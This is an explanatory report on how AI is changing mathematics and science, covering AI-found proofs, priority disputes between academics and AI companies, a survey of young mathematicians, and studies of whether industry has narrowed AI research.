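The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distill the ideas from Alpöge's code. A Lean check can also give false confidence in a written argument. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, but anyone who studies the written version is reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

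A proof is also weak evidence of how good the model is. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, roughly 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced no solution to the other Millennium problems in that release. An academic would have to rerun the experiment to learn how often such a system fails or how much the staff's guidance helped, and only OpenAI can do that.

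### What early-career mathematicians expect

Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. The respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, so the results reflect the summer's discoveries and Navier–Stokes, but not the Riemann hypothesis. The figures in the table are from *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026).

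| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics since mid-July | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart, MIT mathematics survey"), the students had planned only a small survey of their own department, to collect material for a letter about the difficulties AI was causing. They emphasised that participation was voluntary and that the sample isn't representative. People with complaints had more reason to answer. The main question also records only the direction of change, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has given up. Payroll records like those that Akcigit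 and colleagues used will eventually show how many of them left.

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI. Only 8% had decided to, and 56% were undecided. The question covered both leaving the field and choosing another topic, so the answers don't measure how far research agendas have moved. In a written answer, one pure mathematician reported that several papers their collaborators were writing were no longer worth publishing after that year's AI announcements.

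Others had become secretive. Some no longer discussed current work at conferences or listed future directions at the end of a paper, because a colleague might use a good model to solve the problem first. In one account, a research group shared a problem with a visitor on the understanding that they would all work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed them an AI-generated proof.

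Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in explaining the proofs that machines find. More than half of the respondents would rather leave mathematics than do only that. Their reluctance is a little surprising, because explaining a proof requires understanding it, and they said they chose mathematics more for deep understanding and beauty than for solving problems. But several doubted that anybody would pay for such work, or suspected that AI would soon do it as well.

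### Buckmaster and OpenAI

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on blowup with Alpöge for about a year before OpenAI started working on it. They treated it as a personal project, separate from their employers, and used several companies' models, including OpenAI's programming tool Codex, where they put their drafts. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They wanted to spend weeks making it readable, but when word got out they published just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours ahead of OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

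Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the problem after information about their work reached it. He was alarmed to hear that its proof used a smooth outside force, since he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions. He says he was told that the model hadn't looked up user data, but got no answer about training. He also says he isn't accusing anyone and doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

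OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and it acknowledges that the pair's result on the forced Euler problem came first. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

The choice of route is weaker evidence than it first seems. OpenAI says it gave its agents every official version of the problem, two of which allow a smooth force, and any agent could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The rumour may have mattered more than any data, because it gave a company with enormous computing power reason to think the time was right to try. But only OpenAI can examine the model's training data. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show where the ideas came from.

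### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic

A similar dispute began in biology the same month. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

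Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times. If both accounts are accurate, the two groups may have found the same thing in the same public databases. Biologists can test whether the enzymes exist and what they do, but they cannot check Anthropic's logs.

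### Unfinished work in a competitor's tools

Academics have kept unpublished work on companies' computers for decades, in email and online documents. The risk was small because companies such as Google weren't trying to prove the same theorems as the mathematicians who used their services. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with their customers for the same discoveries, and they can put thousands of agents on a promising problem in an afternoon. Researchers who avoid these companies' models may fall behind colleagues who use them, but those who use them have to trust the company's rules on training with their data and on staff access to it.

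A contract can forbid training on a customer's data, but it can't prevent rumours. Running an open-weight model on a university's own computers would keep drafts private, but the model would be weaker. Publishing early protects a claim to priority, but it leads to papers like the one Buckmaster apologised for. Even Alpöge, inside a company, wasn't wholly free to choose when to announce a result. He wrote that the timing of the Riemann announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect" and that he had discussed it with Anthropic's leadership.

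### Mathematicians who expect to gain

People outside the companies have also had successes, using models anyone can pay for. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* gives an example from its author's own team, which was working on the Monster group, a gigantic algebraic object. A mathematician outside the team used ChatGPT to devise a more intricate version of an existing algorithm, then ran it on a supercomputing cluster for 43 hours. The team would have needed months to develop the method. He could have published alone but invited them to write a joint paper.

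Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his career stage, and has used it to prove and formalise new theorems. His career stage probably explains much of the difference between his view and the MIT survey. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* found many optimists among more than 20 mathematicians, including incoming graduate students, but those interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes result.

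The most ambitious programme is *Mathematics of the Future*, by Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) of MIT's mathematics department. They expect AI to open up far more mathematics than people could have explored alone. They want mathematicians to use it to repair and formalise the existing literature, and to give up the "ownership culture" in which careers depend on who proved what first. Departments would hire people for their talks, discussion and mentoring as well as their papers. If universities did this, losing a race to OpenAI would do much less harm to a young mathematician's career, but hiring committees have yet to adopt the reform.

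In October the Simons Foundation, a major private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for workshops and for checking AI-assisted results. OpenAI later said it would extend free use of its models to as many as 200,000 researchers. This lets more academics use strong models, but on the companies' terms. DeepTech reports one scholar's objection that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdoctoral posts, and that most of it will go to checking the output of the companies' models.

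## Whether industry leadership has narrowed AI research

The programme that the Simons Foundation runs with OpenAI and Anthropic may draw mathematicians towards problems that suit the two companies. AI researchers have worried about something similar for years, usually under the name of "narrowing", but people use that word for three different claims:

- Companies study fewer topics than universities.
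- Academics take up topics because companies have chosen them.
- AI tools lead scientists in all fields to study fewer topics, whoever makes the tools.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. If Google's researchers worked only on language models and no academics copied them, universities would still study everything they did before. An AI tool could also narrow the range of research in biology even if a university had built it.

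The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can compare companies with universities by sorting equal numbers of papers from each by topic, though this leaves out companies' unpublished research. Showing that academics follow companies would require tracking academics before and after they took a company's money or worked with its staff, alongside similar academics who did neither. Testing the effect of AI tools requires tracking both scientists who adopted them and scientists who didn't. Most of the field-wide evidence comes from sorting papers because it is much easier than tracking people.

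### Measuring how varied a set of papers is

Here are two invented sets of ten papers.

| Topic | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 7 | 3 |
| Computer vision | 1 | 3 |
| Medical uses | 1 | 2 |
| Law and ethics | 1 | 2 |

Both sets cover four topics, but Set B is more varied. Shannon entropy, a common measure of variety, is the sum of −p × ln p over all topics, where p is each topic's share of the papers. For four topics, it ranges from 0, when all the papers are on one topic, to 1.39, when they are evenly spread. It is 0.94 for Set A and 1.37 for Set B. Another measure, the Herfindahl index, is the chance that two papers drawn at random have the same topic (putting the first back before drawing the second). It is 52% for Set A and 26% for Set B.

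Neither measure accounts for how different the topics are. The Rao–Stirling index does, because it averages the distance between the topics of two randomly drawn papers. If translation and summarising are 0.2 apart, a set of papers split evenly between them scores 0.1, since half of the draws pair a topic with itself. If translation and brain scans are 0.9 apart, an even split between those two scores 0.45.

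All three measures depend on shares, which can mislead in a fast-growing field. If Set B gains 20 papers on language models and the other three topics keep all of theirs, its entropy falls to 0.80, below Set A's. A falling score can therefore mean that one topic has grown much faster than the others without displacing any work on them.

### Company papers and university papers

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied such measures to AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before journals or conferences publish them. A program found 750 topics by grouping words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, and the researchers removed 193 that were too general or made no sense.

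The variety of topics across the field rose sharply after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Because a larger collection of papers usually covers more topics, Klinger and his co-authors compared companies with everybody else by repeatedly drawing 1,000 papers from each group. The papers with a company author were less varied on every measure. They focused more on language, vision, advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware. The rest focused more on health, law and ethics, and methods other than deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers).

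About 60% of the company papers also had a university co-author, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two sectors. The result was also weaker when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, allowing for how much each one published. In 13 of the 18 versions of this calculation, the gap between companies and others was less than twice its standard error, so it could easily be chance. In the other five, companies were narrower. The paper's table marks all 18 results as at least weakly significant, which can't be right.

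MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Google and Microsoft were among the organisations that covered the narrowest range of topics for the amount they published. The margins of error are wide, but a famous American university's choice of topics may be closer to Google's than to that of a small university elsewhere.

Those data stop more than two years before ChatGPT. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) is a newer study of about 9,250 papers with public code from four areas of AI. Academic papers had higher entropy in every area, again in samples of equal size. Papers with a company author also tended to combine topics in more conventional ways. Only about 470 of the papers, or 5%, came from companies alone, and requiring public code excludes a lot of theory and anything a company kept private. Still, the two studies used different sources and found similar results, so companies'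 published research is probably somewhat narrower than academic research.

### What companies leave out of safety research

Safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable and prevent harm, is a useful place to look for bias in topic choice, because the results can embarrass the company that pays for them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model classed 1,178 of them as safety research.

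The companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, training a model to behave as its makers intend. Most of this work concerned models that were not yet in use. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to harm from products already in use. The table shows some of the results, with each joint paper divided among its authors' institutions.

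| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine, and a relatively large amount on errors that make a product less useful to its buyers, which is about what one would expect from their incentives. But the numbers are tiny, and a keyword search misses any paper that uses other words. Universities neglected these subjects nearly as much. Together, the eight subjects in the search accounted for 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers.

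Companies may well study these problems and keep the results to themselves. They have records of what users ask and what goes wrong, and Strauss and his colleagues want them to share these records with outside researchers under legal protection. Unpublished research would make the companies' agenda broader than it looks, but it wouldn't help an academic who wants to know how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice.

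Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for gaps in the published work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They identified three neglected approaches, including multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. Their September 2024 review, like the later one, covers only what the companies chose to publish.

### Papers that companies fund

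Companies can also influence academics by paying for their research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mainly from 2018 to 2022, and groups them by the funders they acknowledge. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

| Acknowledged funder | Papers | Median citations | h-index | Average age of cited work (years) |
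|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 4.79 |
| Public or non-profit bodies only | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4.92 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 5.03 |

According to the paper's abstract, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which isn't a fair comparison because the citation threshold differs between groups. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, so company-funded papers needed only 570 citations to count as highly cited, while publicly funded papers needed 893. Median citation counts are a better guide, and the median for company-funded papers is still about twice that for publicly funded ones.

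The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity" and a "larger recency bias", but both effects are small. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, and the other two groups had an even stronger bias towards papers from their own group. Company-funded papers also cited work that was about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited.

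Acknowledgements are also an unreliable way to identify company research. Google's employees have little reason to thank Google for funding, so many papers from inside companies are probably in the "none" row. The data also leave out NeurIPS.

### Why citations can't show who followed whom

Even a perfect count of citations would not show whether companies have narrowed AI research. Suppose a company publishes a paper on language models, and three years later twice as many academics work on language models and cite it. The academics may have followed the company, or both may have responded to the same discovery, that large neural networks trained on graphics processors worked surprisingly well. Researchers on any topic also cite a company's paper because they use its free software, such as Meta's PyTorch. Companies also tend to fund researchers who are already successful, whose papers would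 have attracted citations anyway.

Difference-in-differences, which economists used to study AlphaFold 2, would be a better test. Suppose that academics with company funding raise the share of their papers on language models from 20% to 50%, while academics without it go from 10% to 40%. The funded group ends up more focused on language models and probably cites companies more, but both groups' shares rose by 30 percentage points, so the funding explains none of the change.

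That test would still miss any influence that reaches everyone at once. BERT was free to academics with and without Google funding, and it changed what both groups did, so the history of particular models is in some ways better evidence than the citation counts. The LAION volunteers said they collected captioned images because of CLIP and DALL-E.

Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received roughly twice as many citations as others, after allowing for topic and year. They suggested that companies might be steering the field through these papers. But they called their analysis descriptive, and called for research on whether researchers change topics after they start working with a company.

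### Academic habits and academic choices

Apart from their choice of topics, academics could be adopting companies' ways of working. Houssard tested this by comparing how teams handled their papers and code. Academic-only teams were more likely to formally publish a paper, at 23% compared with 5% for company teams, though both figures are low enough to suggest that the database missed many conference papers. Academics mostly treated code as a supplement to the paper. Projects with a company author were better documented and had more contributors, with an average of 29 main contributors against 17 in a sample of popular projects.

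Purely academic teams kept their own habits. Mixed teams behaved more like companies in how they published and what they studied, and their work was the most successful overall, in citations and in the popularity of their code. Houssard concludes that if the two sectors are converging, it is through these joint projects. But because the study compares teams and doesn't follow individuals, it can't show that anyone changed. The academics who wanted to work with Google may have already thought like engineers.

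For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in the United States, Britain and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023. Some said they had adjusted their research agendas to suit industry. Others continued much the same work but described it in terms that companies would like. One humanities scholar would have preferred more traditional work, but had made a practical choice to build "a research agenda that could get funded".

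Much of the pressure came from universities and public funders, which reward research with "impact". In practice, this often means applied work with an outside partner. Many of the academics had insecure jobs and expected to move between universities and companies, so they had another reason to stay on good terms with industry. Several were less afraid of companies' influence than of companies losing interest in their work.

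These interviews are the most direct evidence that some academics follow industry. They can't show how many, because Berman and his co-authors give no counts and recruited only from university networks that present themselves as working on AI. Such networks often depend on industry partnerships, so their members are probably more willing than most academics to adapt to industry. The interviews also suggest that a government could reduce companies' influence fairly cheaply if it stopped rewarding academics for finding industry partners.

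### AI tools and the range of science

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published by Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Nature* in January 2026, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. They covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but not computer science or mathematics. A fine-tuned version of BERT picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, that used AI.

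Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But as a group, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. To measure this range, the researchers used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates that put similar papers close together. They then took samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

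A measure based on the paper farthest from the centre can depend heavily on that one paper. If four papers lie at 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, their centre is 4 and the farthest paper is 6 away. Moving that paper to 6 shifts the centre to 3 and reduces the distance to 3. The researchers guarded against this by drawing 1,000 samples in each field, and AI papers also had lower entropy, so the result isn't due to one unusual paper.

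They also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work used AI. They take this as a sign that scientists crowd around a few popular results without building on each other's papers. The best explanation they found for the narrower range was that scientists used AI most where there was already plenty of data to train it on.

A more basic problem is that papers sharing any method will probably look alike, if only because their abstracts use the same vocabulary. Papers based on electron microscopes, for example, might cover less ground than a random selection of papers. AI papers narrow science as a whole only if their authors would otherwise have studied something more unusual, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully establish cause and effect. The results also have little to do with companies, since some of the most common methods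 in the sample were support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques much older than BERT.

AlphaFold 2 is a company-built counterexample. Hill and Stein found that basic research shifted towards less-studied proteins after its release. This may still fit the explanation about data, because the model's predictions gave biologists information about proteins for which data had been scarce.

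If companies' newest models were setting the agenda for science, one would expect scientists to use them. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied 522,248 papers that cite foundation models. They used a language model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether researchers had used the cited model or only mentioned it. Counting every citation as use would have overstated use by 160%, which is another reason to be careful with citation studies.

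By 2024, about 1.5% of scientific publications used or adapted a foundation model. The share was 38% in linguistics and 4.3% in engineering. Scientists mostly chose small, old models. Nearly three-quarters of the models they used in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, whereas about three-quarters of the models that developers built that year had more. In physics, the typical model was six years old. Since 2019, 78% of the models in use had been open-weight, and image-analysis models were the most common type.

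Trišović and her co-authors worry that scientists are missing the benefits of larger models. Papers that used a model ten times the size received about 1.2 times as many citations, but a laboratory that can afford a bigger model usually has other advantages too. A biologist who counts cells in photographs may need only a network from 2015. The study does not count scientists who use a chatbot without citing it, and it mainly covers free-to-read papers in English. Even so, it suggests that most of science did not yet depend on companies' latest products, at least until 2024.

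### University papers and the methods companies adopted

Universities still study the models that companies lead in building. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight AI conferences from 2022 to 2024, a period in which the share of accepted papers about foundation models rose from 2% to 35%. Academics wrote about three-quarters of the foundation model papers, with 4,851 from academia and 1,425 from industry. Google and Microsoft each produced more than any single university.

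The team assigned each paper to the first institution listed for its senior author. This rule is rough, since a paper could count as academic even if most of its authors worked at Google. The total is also larger than the number of accepted papers, so it apparently includes some that the conferences rejected.

These figures show that companies haven't driven academics out of the subject, but not that academics set the agenda. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, and nearly half were about using finished models. Meta's Llama was the most common choice. The sudden move of a third of the papers to one subject could also mean that academics were following companies, although they could equally have been following the results.

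Academic research also influences industry. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics often develop the basic concepts that companies later refine, and cite neural networks, reinforcement learning and Transformers as examples. Transformers are a poor example because Google designed them, although the attention mechanism they use came from a university.

Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released FlashAttention in 2022. A Transformer compares every token in a text with every other, so a text of 8,192 tokens needs a table of about 67 million scores for each attention head. Programs used to write this table to the graphics processor's main memory and read it back, which could take longer than the calculation. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. The result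 matches the standard method's apart from rounding. PyTorch added FlashAttention in 2023, and researchers at Meta and Nvidia co-authored a 2024 version.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, came from Stanford in 2023. Companies commonly taught chatbots to give better answers by asking people which of two answers they preferred, training a second model to predict those preferences, and then using reinforcement learning to make the chatbot score well with the second model. DPO does without the second model and the reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, its error is:

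error = −ln σ(β × (ln r₁ − ln r₂))

Here r₁ is how many times more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and r₂ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the error responds to changes in the ratios. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the error is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer becomes half as likely, with β at 0.1, the error falls to 0.63. Many groups that couldn't manage reinforcement learning could use this method, and Meta used it to train Llama 3.

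In both cases academics improved something that companies were already doing, and companies adopted the result because they needed it. An academic with an idea that no company needs has a harder time. Neural networks were unfashionable for long periods before they succeeded, and AlphaGo combined them with an older method, tree search. Klinger and colleagues use this history to argue that governments should keep unfashionable lines of research alive. They admit that some of the variety in university research may persist only because researchers lack the skills or equipment to use better methods. They also see no easy way for a public funder to tell a neglected good idea from a bad one, because the people who know most about an idea are usually the ones asking for the money.
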